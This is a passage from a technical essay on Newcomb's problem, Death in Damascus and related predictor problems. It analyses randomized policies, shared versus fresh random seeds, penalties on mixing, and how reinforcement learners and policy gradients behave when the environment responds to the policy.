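Mixing gains (1 − p)K and costs c × p(1 − p), so it loses money whenever cp exceeds K. Therefore, always one-boxing is the only best policy if c exceeds K/t (derivation). With t = 1/2, any c above $2,000 is enough.

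The table compares average payoffs under four rules, with c = $3,000 for the graded fine (derivation).

| p | Strict penalty | Tolerance of 1% | 100 copies must all one-box | Threshold of 1/2 with graded fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.999 | $1 | $1,000,001 | $904,793 | $999,998 |
| 0.99 | $10 | $1,000,010 | $366,042 | $999,980 |
| 0.9 | $100 | $100 | $127 | $999,830 |
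| 0.5 | $500 | $500 | $500 | $999,750 |
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The graded fine makes p = 1 the best policy and costs an agent that slips once in 1,000 times only about $2. It is the mildest of the four rules. A designer who wants p to be very close to 1 may find it too mild, since an agent that flips a fair coin loses only $250 compared with a firm one-boxer. A larger c fixes this but raises the cost of honest mistakes in the same proportion. The rule still requires a predictor that can tell which side of the threshold p is on.

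Another option is to fine the agent only when the forecast is wrong. Under a threshold of 1/2, an agent with p at or above 1/2 then averages M + (1 − p)(K − L), where L is the fine, so any L above $1,000 makes p = 1 best (derivation). Because this penalizes only unpredictability, an agent whose coin the predictor can foresee never pays the fine, and an agent that sometimes slips pays only when it does.

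But this fine changes Newcomb's problem. If the box is full, a player who takes both boxes now gets M + K − L, which is less than the M she would get by taking one, so two-boxing is no longer better in every case. The fine for disagreement between two copies doesn't have this effect, because the copies have already agreed or disagreed before the player chooses, and taking both boxes still pays her $1,000 more either way.

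## Problems in which the best policy is random

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that always takes one box gets the million under all three rules, and randomizing could earn it at most another $1,000 under any of them. In other problems, the agent's whole reward can depend on whether the predictor foresees its random draw.

### What a shared seed is worth

Take any problem with two actions, 1 and 0, in which the payoff depends only on the agent's action and the predictor's forecast. Write u10 for the payoff when the agent takes action 1 and the predictor forecasts action 0, and similarly u11, u01 and u00. Let p be the probability of action 1, which in Newcomb's problem is taking one box. With a shared seed, the forecast always matches the action, so the average payoff is

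p × u11 + (1 − p) × u00.

If the predictor instead simulates the agent once with a fresh seed, forecast and action are independent, and the average is

p² × u11 + (1 − p)² × u00 + p(1 − p) × (u10 + u01).

Subtracting the second from the first gives the value of a shared seed to the agent (derivation):

p(1 − p) × [u11 + u00 − u10 − u01].

A simulation with a fresh seed can be wrong in two ways, each with probability p(1 − p). Sharing the seed eliminates both kinds of mistake and makes each of the two kinds of correct forecast more likely by p(1 − p). The bracket adds up the effects of these changes.

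In Newcomb's problem, the bracket is M + K − 0 − (M + K) = 0, which is why sharing the seed did not change the average.

The bracket is positive in problems that reward matching choices. In a coordination game that Bell and colleagues use, the agent and a partner with the same policy get 2 each if both choose a, 1 each if both choose b, and nothing otherwise, so the bracket is 3. Tossing a fair coin earns each of them 1.5 on average if they share the toss and 0.75 if they toss separately. Always choosing a earns 2, so neither should toss a coin.

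The bracket also determines whether randomizing can be best against a fresh seed, because it is the coefficient of p² in the average payoff. If it is zero or positive, the graph of the payoff is straight or curves upward, and some deterministic policy is best. If it is negative, the graph curves downward and peaks at

p = (u10 + u01 − 2 × u00) / (2 × [u10 + u01 − u11 − u00]),

provided this lies between 0 and 1 (derivation). So whenever the best policy against a fresh seed has to be random, a shared seed makes that policy worth less.

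### Death in Damascus

In *Death in Damascus*, the traveller survives only if she and Death go to different cities. Bell and colleagues score survival as 10 and death as 0. Suppose she goes to one of the two cities with probability p, and Death goes wherever a single simulation of her goes. If the simulation uses a fresh random seed, her average score is 20p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2, where it is 5. If it shares her seed, it always makes the same choice as she does, so she averages 0 whatever her policy.

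If the traveller is equally likely to go to either city, Death gains nothing by reading her probabilities instead of simulating her. If she goes to Damascus with probability p and Death goes there with probability s, she survives with probability p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s, which is 1/2 for every s when p = 1/2 (derivation). Knowing p does help Death if she favours one city. If she goes to Damascus 60% of the time, she survives 48% of the time against a Death who simulates her and 40% of the time against one who always picks the likelier city. The even mix is her best policy against both, and Death can do better against it only by foreseeing the draw itself.

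A penalty on randomizing hurts the agent far more here than in Newcomb's problem, where it only removes a small profit. If Death waits in both cities for any traveller who randomizes, every policy earns 0, because only randomizing could have saved her. A graded penalty of c × p(1 − p) is milder. The even mix remains best as long as c is below 20, although its value falls to 5 − c/4. Above 20, the traveller does best to pick one city with certainty, even though she will die there (derivation).

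Bell and colleagues also use an asymmetric version, in which meeting Death in Aleppo pays 5 instead of 0. They chose it for their learning experiments because its best policy is easy to tell apart from an even mix, which an agent may follow simply because it hasn't learned anything yet. If p is now the probability of going to Aleppo, the average payoff against a fresh seed is

20p − 15p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 6.67. An even mix earns 6.25 and always going to Aleppo earns 5. With a shared seed the average is 5p, so the traveller should always go to Aleppo.

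| How Death chooses a city | Best probability of going to Aleppo | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| He shares the traveller's seed | 1 | 5 |
| He simulates her once with a fresh seed | 2/3 | 6.67 |
| He knows p and picks the likelier city (Aleppo in a tie) | 1/2 | 7.50 |
| He waits in both cities if she mixes | 1 | 5 |

A traveller who is wrong about the rule can lose a lot. Going to Aleppo two-thirds of the time earns only 3.33 if Death has the seed. A traveller who always goes to Aleppo for fear that Death has the seed gives up 1.67 if Death doesn't have it.

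Suppose Death foresees the draw only with probability r, for instance because his replay of a language model is sometimes inaccurate, and otherwise has only a fresh-seed simulation. In the symmetric version, the even mix is still best for every r below 1, and is worth 5(1 − r). In the asymmetric version, the best policy goes to Aleppo with higher probability as r rises. The probability is 11/12 at r = 0.6, and 1 from r = 2/3 upwards (derivation).

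### When the other party is the same policy

Some problems without a predictor have the same structure. Zollman (2020) retells one of them, Piccione and Rubinstein's problem of the absentminded driver, in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*. A philosophy professor driving home has to pass two identical barns and turn off just after the second. If she turns after the first, she gets hopelessly lost, whereas she notices her mistake sooner if she never turns. She is so absorbed in thought that when she reaches a barn, she can't remember whether she has already passed one. She must therefore follow the same policy at both.

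Let the payoffs be 0 for turning too early, 4 for getting home and 1 for never turning, and let p be the probability of driving on at a barn. A deterministic professor never gets home. She earns 0 if she always turns and 1 if she always drives on. If she makes an independent draw at each barn, she averages

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The best p is 2/3, which earns 4/3 on average. If a single random draw decides what she does at both barns, she either turns at the first or doesn't turn at all. Her average is then p, so she should always drive on, which earns 1 (derivation).

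Zollman argues that the professor will not want to carry out the best plan, but at a barn the plan is worth exactly as much as turning for certain. Zollman sets the value of getting home at 3, which makes the best p equal to 3/4 and the plan's value 9/8. When the professor notices a barn, she calculates a probability of 3/7 that it is the second, so turning is worth 3/7 × 3 = 9/7. Zollman compares this with 9/8, which is the plan's value as seen from her office. At a barn, the plan is worth 9/8 if the barn is the first and 3/2 if it is the second, and weighting these by 4/7 and 3/7 also gives 9/7 (derivation). This agrees with Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem that an agent who uses thirding can endorse the best policy.

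A program's result depends on whether its random generator is reset between the barns. If the program restarts the generator from the same seed at each barn, the two draws are identical and the program can earn at most 1. If the generator keeps running, a program with a good seed can earn much more than 4/3, because the generator's state serves as a memory that the professor lacks. For example, a program could use the toy generator from the first section and drive on when the number is below 8. From the seed 6, the generator produces 1 and then 8, so the program drives on at the first barn, turns at the second, and earns 4 every time.

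Douglas Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, from 1983, does the same with twenty people. Each may send a telegram, and they can't communicate. If exactly one telegram arrives, its sender wins a billion dollars. If none or several arrive, nobody wins anything. The twenty are supposed to reason alike, so each can treat the others as further runs of her own policy. If everybody sends a telegram with probability 1/20, exactly one arrives with probability

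20 × (1/20) × (19/20)¹⁹ = 0.377.

This is the best they can do with separate draws. The chance of success falls to 27% if each sends a telegram with probability 1/10, and to 31% if the probability is 1/40 (derivation). If they all share one draw, either all twenty send a telegram or none do, so they never succeed.

A common draw fails because all twenty people also have the same information. If each wore a different number from 1 to 20, they could use a shared seed to pick a number, and only the person wearing it would send a telegram. They would then succeed every time, and each person would have a 5% chance of winning, compared with 1.9% when they draw separately.

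### Whether causal decision theory can value a coin

*Dicing with Death* (2014), by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, considers a traveller whose appointment with Death is already written in Death's book. For a small fee, a merchant offers to toss a fair coin to decide which city she goes to. Death can predict whether she accepts the offer, but not how the coin lands. If what matters is how well her policy does, she would gladly pay. Ahmed argues that causal decision theory tells her not to, and that the theory is therefore false. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* sets out the case and then defends the theory.

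Suppose she believes with probability x that Death is in Damascus. Under causal decision theory, going to Aleppo is worth 10x to her, staying in Damascus is worth 10(1 − x), and the coin is worth 5 minus the fee. At least one of the cities is always worth 5 or more, so the coin is never the best option. Under evidential decision theory, either city is worth about 0, because choosing a city is evidence that Death is there. The coin is then the best option at any fee below 5.

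Zollman explains why the problem is general. In standard decision theory, a coin toss is worth the average of the options it decides between, so it can't be worth more than the better option unless the toss itself has effects. In Zollman's example, an acquaintance offers his guest a plate with a large cookie and a small one. He will think her greedy if she takes the large one and too modest if she takes the small one, but he approves of people who toss a coin. Causal decision theory can recommend the coin here, but not in Ahmed's problem, where the coin doesn't affect where Death is waiting.

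One reply is that the traveller would waste her money by paying the merchant for a coin, because her own deliberation can already make her choice random. As she leans towards Aleppo, she becomes more confident that Death is there, which makes Damascus look better, and the reverse happens when she leans towards Damascus. In a model of deliberation that goes back to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, she ends up exactly undecided. She then has to break the tie somehow, and William Harper concludes that such an agent "will have reasoned himself into becoming a chance device". Lu adds that Death couldn't foresee the result even by simulating her perfectly, because the simulated traveller would end up undecided too.

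That last step assumes that she breaks the tie with private randomness. If she is a program, a predictor that has her seed can foresee the tie-break too. Soares and Levinstein (2017) describe such a case in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. The traveller values her life at $1,000, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1. Her deliberation settles on a probability of 0.5005 of staying and 0.4995 of fleeing, and she then follows a mental coin with those odds. She can't predict the coin, but Death knows how it will land, so she dies whichever city she chooses.

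Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post, also called *Dicing with death*, separates the cases. The entries below are an agent's average payoffs from following each theory when causal decision theory leaves her undecided.

| Death foresees the merchant's coin | Death foresees how she breaks a tie | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5 | 5 − fee |
| Yes | No | 5 | 0 |
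| No | Yes | 0 | 5 − fee |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's objection depends on the third row. Causal decision theory does better in the first two rows, but they are only weak evidence against evidential decision theory. An evidential decision theorist who could choose to let her own tie-break decide would expect 5 from doing so, and wouldn't pay the merchant either.

For the third row, Schwarz doubts that causal decision theory recommends staying undecided. If Death foresees how she will break the tie, staying undecided means certain death, and either city looks better. But no other state of mind is stable either. If she is sure that she will buy the coin, she expects Death to have picked a city without knowing where she will be, so she could save the fee by going straight to Aleppo, with the same chance of survival. Schwarz makes the fee the loss of both arms for vividness. Perhaps the theory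 gives no recommendation here, or perhaps it needs an extra rule for choosing among unstable options. He notes that buying the coin is the best of these options by one natural measure.

Lu's other defence compares two penalty kicks. In both, the goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties, and the kicker has a gadget that randomizes the direction of her shot but leaves a small scar. In the first case, the goalkeeper reads her movements as she kicks, so she should use the gadget, as causal decision theory recommends. In the second, he makes his prediction when she steps onto the pitch, then shuts his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget doesn't help her in the second case and still leaves a scar, and that Ahmed's coin is like the gadget in that case.

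The second case is less favourable to Lu than it appears. If the goalkeeper can foresee a kicker's ordinary choices but not the gadget's, kickers who use the gadget score half the time and the others score 1% of the time. Lu accepts that causal decision theorists would do badly against Death, but says that they are just in an unlucky situation. This is the old disagreement about Newcomb's problem over whether to judge a choice by the policy it belongs to or by its effects once the prediction is fixed. A causal decision theorist who could commit herself before Death wrote in his book would pay almost 5 for the coin, because her commitment would affect what he wrote (derivation).

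Zollman adds that the coin helps the traveller only by making her unpredictable to Death. Her own uncertainty doesn't help her, and going to Aleppo for certain would work just as well if Death couldn't foresee it. It also matters when Death makes his prediction. If he can still read her mind after the toss, she will want to toss another coin as soon as she sees how the first one landed.

### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

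The traveller in Ahmed's problem was in trouble before the merchant arrived, but the buyer in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) could walk away without losing anything. Two boxes are on sale for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

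A purchased box contains money only a quarter of the time, so the buyer loses $0.25 on average, and evidential decision theory recommends not buying. A causal decision theorist reasons that the contents are already fixed and that at least one box is full. He must therefore give at least one box a probability of 1/2 or more of being full. He values that box at $1.50 or more, which exceeds its $1 price, so he buys it.

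Oesterheld and Conitzer then add an earlier decision. The prediction is made on Sunday and the sale is on Tuesday. On Monday the seller offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer knows he will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays. He loses $0.20 for certain, when he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

The buyer could toss a coin, but whether this works depends on what the seller knows about the toss. The table gives the buyer's average gain, assuming the seller predicts as well as each rule allows (derivation).

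| Buyer's policy | Seller shares his seed | Seller simulates him once with a fresh seed | Seller fills neither box if he mixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always buys the same box | −$1.00 | −$1.00 | −$1.00 |
| Tosses a fair coin between the boxes | −$1.00 | +$0.50 | −$1.00 |
| Buys each box with probability 1/3 | −$0.67 | +$0.67 | −$0.67 |
| Never buys | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With a private coin, the buyer makes money from the seller. He does best by declining a third of the time, because when the simulated buyer declines, the seller fills both boxes. Under the other two rules, he should never buy.

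Oesterheld and Conitzer give several answers to the objection. A deterministic program cannot be unpredictable to a seller who has its code, and a decision theory should still apply to such a program. A causal decision theorist also never strictly prefers flipping the coin, so he may break ties alphabetically instead, which the seller can exploit. The seller also doesn't need to be right 75% of the time. If she is right 55% of the time, any prize between $2.00 and $2.22 tempts the buyer and still leaves her a profit.

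A seller can also punish randomizing, but this may fail if she follows Nozick's rule and leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will toss a coin. A buyer who thinks she expects a coin toss will believe that both boxes are empty, and won't buy. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore suggest that she watch him, and empty the boxes if she sees him take out a coin. Tossing the coin then causes the loss, so causal decision theory advises against it. The buyer goes back to picking a box by deliberation, at least one box again looks worth more than $1, and he loses money as before.

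They also mention a modification of causal decision theory that avoids the loss without tossing a coin. The buyer considers several probability distributions, including one in which the first box is probably empty and another in which the second probably is, and judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Buying either box then looks like a bad deal, so he declines, although he would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

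This buyer does value having a coin to toss (derivation). At least one box is full, so tossing a coin to choose between them is worth at least $0.50 on every distribution, and he prefers it to declining. He would pay Ahmed's merchant for the same reason. This preference helps him if the coin is private, but a seller who can foresee the toss takes $1 from him every time. Zollman raises another difficulty for anyone who judges options by their worst case. Once the coin has selected a box, that box looks as bad as it did before the toss, and the buyer would rather not buy it.

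## What learning algorithms do under each rule

Always one-boxing is the best or nearly the best policy in Newcomb's problem under all three rules, but a learning algorithm has to learn this by trying actions and shifting its policy towards those that earned more reward. Whether this leads to one-boxing depends mainly on whether the predictor foresees the action the learner draws or only the learner's probabilities.

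### Action values

Value-based algorithms estimate the average reward that follows each action, called its action value. Suppose the learner plays Newcomb's problem many times with a fixed p and averages its rewards separately for each action (derivation). With a shared seed, the predictor foresees each draw, so one-boxing always pays M and two-boxing always pays K. The learner raises p and ends up one-boxing.

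If the predictor simulates the learner once with a fresh seed, the box is full with probability p whichever action the learner draws. One-boxing pays pM on average and two-boxing pays pM + K. That is $900,000 against $901,000 at p = 0.9, and $500,000 against $501,000 at p = 0.5, so the learner lowers p in both cases. It ends up two-boxing and getting $1,000, although each change looked like an improvement. Yet each policy's expected reward, pM + (1 − p)K, is the same under both rules.

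The same thing happens with any predictor that responds only to p. For any fill function f, one-boxing pays f(p)M and two-boxing pays f(p)M + K. A learner that compares actions while its policy stays fixed never observes how f changes with p.

Even an unreliable replay of the learner's draw changes this. Suppose the predictor foresees the draw with probability r and otherwise relies on a fresh-seed simulation. One-boxing then pays rM − K more than two-boxing, so with the standard payoffs the learner learns to one-box if r is above 0.001 (derivation). An unreliable replay of a language model could therefore be enough to make it learn to one-box.

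*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) describes an early experiment with a predictor of the action itself. A simulated underwater robot must decide whether to repair an oil leak, with payoffs like those in Newcomb's problem. The prediction matched the robot's action with a fixed probability, and repairing has the higher expected payoff when this probability is above 0.75. The learners repaired when the probability was high and refused when it was low. Near 0.75, the standard algorithm SARSA chose more or less at random. These results, averaged over 50 runs of 10,000 steps, agree with the derivation for predictors that foresee the action.

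With the standard payoffs, the drift to two-boxing under fresh-seed simulation would be slow. At p = 1/2, the reward for either action has a standard deviation of $500,000, and the learner has to detect a difference of $1,000. It needs 500,000 trials of each action to bring the standard error of that difference down to $1,000 (derivation). With a shared seed, one trial of each action is enough. Experimenters usually choose payoffs that are closer together. Bell and colleagues use boxes that hold 10 and 5, so two trials of each action bring the standard error down to the size of the difference.

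### Policy gradients

Bell and colleagues studied only value-based learners and left policy gradients for later work. A policy-gradient method adjusts the parameters of the policy directly. Let p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so that raising the parameter θ makes one-boxing more likely. After each trial, the score-function method (also called REINFORCE) changes θ in proportion to the reward multiplied by the score, the derivative of the log-probability of the action taken. The score is 1 − p for one-boxing and −p for two-boxing. The average change is therefore proportional to

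p(1 − p) × [average reward of one-boxing − average reward of two-boxing].

With a shared seed this is p(1 − p)(M − K), which is the slope of the expected reward with respect to θ. With a fresh-seed simulation it is −p(1 − p)K, although the slope is still p(1 − p)(M − K) (derivation). The method moves θ in the wrong direction because it omits p(1 − p)M, the effect of θ on the simulated copy.

Crediting the simulated action too corrects the estimate. The reward depends on two draws from the same policy, so the correct estimate multiplies the reward by the sum of both scores. The average reward is M higher when the copy one-boxes than when it two-boxes, so the copy's score contributes p(1 − p)M on average, which is the missing term (derivation). With a shared seed there is only one draw, so its score should count once. Counting it twice would double the step without changing its direction.

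*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general formula for environments that change with the learner's policy. The formula adds two terms to the ordinary policy gradient, one for the change in rewards and one for the change in transitions between situations. In Newcomb's problem, the reward term is p(1 − p)M, which agrees with the derivation above. The paper's algorithm needs the derivative of the reward with respect to θ, which requires a model of how the environment responds. A developer who simulates the learner can instead estimate the reward term by crediting the copy.

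*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) derives the same gradient from game theory. It treats the real agent and its simulations as one player who cannot tell which of several points in the game it is at. The gradient of the player's expected payoff sums the effects of an action at all of these points, while the ordinary policy gradient in Newcomb's problem includes only the effect of the real agent's action.

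Even the full gradient leads to one-boxing only under some rules. In the table, an ordinary learner assigns credit only to the action it actually takes and keeps its estimates up to date as its policy changes (derivation).

| Rule | Average reward of one-boxing | Average reward of two-boxing | Where an ordinary learner ends | Where the full gradient leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared seed | M | K | One-boxing | One-boxing |
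| One fresh-seed simulation | pM | pM + K | Two-boxing | One-boxing |
| 100 fresh-seed copies must all one-box | p¹⁰⁰M | p¹⁰⁰M + K | Two-boxing | One-boxing, if p starts above 0.89 |
| Threshold rule | M, or 0 below the threshold | M + K, or K below it | Two-boxing | Two-boxing |
| Strict penalty on mixing | 0 while p is below 1 | K while p is below 1 | Two-boxing | Two-boxing |

Under a threshold rule, expected reward rises as p falls towards the threshold, so the full gradient lowers p until it reaches the threshold, where the policy is best. The next step takes p below the threshold, where the box is empty and the gradient still lowers p. Under the strict penalty, the million is available only at p = 1 exactly, and the gradient at lower values of p doesn't point there. The formula of Basu and colleagues doesn't apply to either rule, because they assume that rewards and transitions change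 smoothly with the policy.

Tewolde and colleagues note that finding the best policy in such games is NP-hard, so gradient methods look instead for policies that no small change improves. They compared several such methods on 61 test problems, some of which involve agents tested in simulation. Regret matching, which plays each action in proportion to how much more the learner would have earned by playing it, usually found a solution much faster than ordinary gradient steps, often by orders of magnitude. It also reached payoffs at least as high. But the methods were given the full description of each game, so they did not have to learn it from rewards.

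### Exploration outside the seed

A shared-seed rule can fail if the learner draws its exploration noise from a separate generator. Suppose the predictor runs an ε-greedy learner's program with the right seed but without the exploration, so it forecasts the action with the higher estimated value. While that action is one-boxing, the box is always full, so one-boxing pays M and exploratory two-boxing pays M + K. The learner's estimate for two-boxing therefore becomes the higher one. The box is then empty, two-boxing pays K, and exploratory one-boxing pays nothing (derivation).

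If the learner discards its old estimates whenever its policy changes, it keeps two-boxing permanently. Many learners instead move an estimate part of the way towards each new reward. Suppose a learner moves its estimate 10% of the way and explores once in 100 trials. By the time it switches to two-boxing, its estimates for both actions are about $1,000,000. Its first two-box trial after the switch will probably pay $1,000, which lowers its estimate for two-boxing to about $900,000. Its estimate for one-boxing hasn't changed, so it switches back to one-boxing. It then takes 44 exploratory trials of two-boxing, or about 4,400 trials in all, before two-boxing looks better again (derivation).

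This learner never settles on one-boxing, yet it one-boxes about 99% of the time and earns about $999,800 on average. It does well because its estimate of one-boxing's value is out of date whenever it switches, so two-boxing looks worse. If both values start at zero and it tries two-boxing first, it will keep two-boxing, because it finds an empty box whenever it explores one-boxing. The same arithmetic applies under a threshold rule, so the table's entry for an ordinary learner under that rule depends on the learner's estimates staying current with its policy.

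A learner that mixes between the two actions, drawing its intended action from the shared seed, is less likely to learn to two-box. With an even mix and 1% exploration, one-boxing averages $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Two-boxing has the higher average only when the learner intends to one-box more than about 99.999% of the time (derivation).

The designer can prevent the problem by drawing the exploration from the shared seed, or by crediting the action the learner intended instead of the one it took. With 1% exploration, intending to one-box earns $1,000,010 on average and intending to two-box earns $990 (derivation).

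### Penalties the learner doesn't notice

An ordinary learner pays the graded fine of c × p(1 − p) without learning to avoid it. The fine depends on p, not on the action taken, so it lowers both action values by the same amount, and two-boxing still looks $1,000 better. The fine also has no effect on the average step of a policy gradient that credits only the real action (derivation).

The result is different if the designer subtracts c × p(1 − p) from the objective that the algorithm maximizes, so that the algorithm differentiates the penalty itself. The average change in θ is then proportional to

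p(1 − p) × [c(2p − 1) − K].

This is positive only if p is above (1 + K/c)/2 (derivation). With c = $3,000, the learner ends up one-boxing if p starts above 2/3 and two-boxing if p starts below it. A larger c moves this threshold closer to 1/2 but never below it, because a penalty on mixing pushes the learner towards whichever action it already favours. If c is at most $1,000, the learner always ends up two-boxing.

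A fine for wrong forecasts has the same effect without any change to the algorithm. Suppose the predictor simulates the learner once with a fresh seed and fines it L when the forecast is wrong. One-boxing incurs the fine with probability 1 − p and two-boxing with probability p, so one-boxing earns L(2p − 1) − K more than two-boxing. This is the same expression with L in place of c (derivation). An ordinary learner responds to this fine because the chance of paying it depends on which action it takes.

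Many algorithms instead reward mixing by adding a bonus of λ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random it is, to encourage exploration. Under fresh-seed simulation, an ordinary policy gradient with this bonus settles at p = 1/(1 + e^(K/λ)), which is below 1/2 however large λ is (derivation).

*Pseudo-visibility* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2021) shows how a rule can accidentally penalize mixing. It proposes training computer-game characters to act as if they couldn't see a player. The environment computes what the character's policy would do if the player were erased from the picture, then penalizes the character if its real action differs. If the policy randomizes and the query uses a new draw, even a character that ignores the player completely will sometimes be penalized. A character that chooses evenly between two actions would be penalized half the time (derivation). The paper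 suggests giving each policy its own random number generator and advancing it only when the policy is trained, so that the query and the real action use the same draw, which turns the penalty into a shared-seed rule.

### Ratifiable policies

The results so far are examples of a general theorem about value-based learners. Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it takes is optimal given the environment's response to the policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, where the box is full with probability p, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always two-box. With a shared seed, the policy affects rewards only through the action, and always one-boxing is the only policy that meets the definition.

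Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges, the limit is strongly ratifiable in every situation the learner keeps visiting. The theorem assumes that the learner's probability of taking the actions it values most approaches 1, and that its values become accurate if its policy converges. The second assumption holds for SARSA and Q-learning, another standard algorithm, if the learner explores forever, uses suitable learning rates, and faces an environment that responds continuously to its policy. The idea behind the proof is that if another action were better under the limiting policy, the learner would eventually discover this and move away from that policy.

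A learner that stops exploring only has to meet a weaker condition, that all the actions it still takes are equally good. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, including one-boxing, so a learner can settle on one-boxing under fresh-seed simulation if it stops trying two-boxing early enough. But some best policies fail the weaker condition too. In one example, action 1 always gives a reward 1 higher than action 2, and both rewards are reduced by 100 × (q − 1/2)², where q is the probability of action 1. The best q is 0.505, but no learner of this kind can stay there, because action 1 always looks better.

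Every environment that responds continuously to the policy has at least one strongly ratifiable policy, but a discontinuous environment may have none. For example, if Death always goes to the city the traveller is more likely to choose, and breaks ties in favour of Aleppo, the other city gives a higher reward under every policy the traveller could have (derivation).

Even if a ratifiable policy exists, a learner may not reach it. In *Death in Damascus* with a predictor that knows only the agent's probabilities, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability. An ε-greedy learner can't converge to this policy, because it always strongly prefers one action as ε shrinks. Softmax learners can mix, so they avoid this obstacle. But Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem in which the only ratifiable policy is again to choose evenly, and the rewards push a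 learner near that policy away from it. They prove that a broad class of learners, including softmax learners whose temperature falls to zero, almost surely never converge on this problem.

Even if the policy never converges, the share of trials on which the learner takes each action may settle. Bell and colleagues prove that, for learners that become nearly deterministic, all actions with a positive long-run share must be equally good when always played. In Newcomb's problem, always one-boxing pays M and always two-boxing pays K, so the learner can't split its time between them in fixed proportions. Their conditions allow one-boxing to have a long-run share of 100% without the policy converging, which resembles the learner above that switched back whenever it tried two-boxing.

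The asymmetric *Death in Damascus* also has only one possible outcome if the shares settle and the learner spreads its exploration evenly over time, which is going to Aleppo almost always (derivation). Always going to Aleppo yields 5, and always staying in Damascus yields 0. An ε-greedy learner that settles would therefore get about 5, less than the 6.67 that the best mix yields.

### Cooling schedules and endless cycles

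Bell and colleagues tested softmax learners on the asymmetric problem, where going to Aleppo with probability 2/3 is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one. The temperature, which sets how random the choice is, was n^(−b) on trial n, so a larger b means faster cooling. After 5,000 trials, the temperature is 0.078 for b = 0.3, 0.014 for b = 0.5 and 0.0002 for b = 1.

They counted a run as successful if the learner valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 trials. This cutoff separates the two outcomes because Aleppo is worth 6.67 under the best mix and only 5 to a learner that always goes there. They ran the learner 20,000 times for each b that is a multiple of 0.025, and 510,000 times for each multiple of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55. The learner converged reliably to the mix if the temperature fell slowly enough. The success rate had a kink at b = 0.5 that appeared reliably in repeated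 experiments.

A softmax learner keeps going to Aleppo two-thirds of the time only if it values Aleppo more than Damascus by ln 2 times the temperature. After 5,000 trials, this gap is about 0.054 with b = 0.3 and about 0.00014 with b = 1. A single reward can change the values by more than the smaller gap, even if they are averages over the whole run (derivation). The kink may have a similar explanation. The sampling error of an average is proportional to n^(−1/2), so for b above 0.5 the temperature falls faster than the error, and chance differences between the values increasingly determine the policy.

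Their other test was rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who chooses each action with the same probability as the learner. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The only ratifiable policy is to play each action with equal probability, which averages −3. The best policy is to play the same action every time, because the opponent does the same and every game is a draw (derivation). But a learner that always plays rock would find that paper wins, so it doesn't stay with rock.

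Bell and colleagues conjecture that softmax learners with slow cooling never converge in this game, and their five published softmax runs support this. In five other runs, an ε-greedy learner that explored 1% of the time moved from one action to another in cycles that grew longer. With a shared seed, the opponent's random draw would match the learner's, so every game would be a tie whatever the learner did.

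### Stable and optimal policies

Machine-learning researchers also study policy-dependent environments, under the name "performative reinforcement learning". For example, a recommendation system may change what its users like. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls a policy performatively optimal if it earns the most once the environment has responded to it, and performatively stable if no other policy would earn more in the environment it has produced. In Newcomb's problem with one fresh-seed simulation, one-boxing is optimal and two-boxing is stable.

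The usual method is to find the best policy for the current environment, deploy it, let the environment respond, and repeat. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier work used this repeated retraining to find stable policies, even though these can be suboptimal. In Newcomb's problem, the first round of retraining would already produce two-boxing, since two-boxing is better whatever the predictor has done (derivation).

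Basu and colleagues compared their gradient method with two methods that aim for stability, running each for 1,000 iterations with 20 random seeds in a grid world that responds to the learner's policy. Their method reached an average return of about 18, or 11 with an entropy bonus. Of the two stability methods, one settled almost immediately and stayed near zero, and the other did not improve notably either. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than this result. For the family of environments they analyse most closely, it allows a shortfall of half the difference between the highest and lowest returns possible under their bound on rewards.

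Mixing over whole policies can help if no single policy is stable. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) considers a learner that draws a policy at the start of each episode, after which the environment responds to the policy drawn. This resembles the lottery over policies in the shared-seed argument, except that the chosen policy may still make private draws. Against the Death who picks the likelier city, the learner could choose at random between a policy that goes to Aleppo 51% of the time and one that goes there 49% of the time. In the symmetric version, it would average 4.9, while no fixed policy could earn more than 5 against the same two responses, so the mixture is nearly stable (derivation).

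Mandal proves that a simple algorithm always finds locally stable mixtures, even if the environment responds discontinuously. Global stability, which also rules out gains from large changes of policy, isn't always attainable when the policy affects transitions. Neither kind of stability produces one-boxing under fresh-seed simulation. If the agent switches to two-boxing while the environments the mixture produced stay fixed, it gains K times the mixture's average p, so a stable mixture must two-box (derivation).

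### Searching over policies

A learner can avoid these problems by comparing policies instead of actions, as the agent does in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026). Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents whose models of the world may all be inaccurate. When such an agent has no basis for assigning probabilities to several models, it rates each policy by its result under the model where that policy does worst. The paper's agent keeps a list of candidate policies with different action probabilities. It calculates the value of each, taking into account how the environment responds to that policy, and follows the best.

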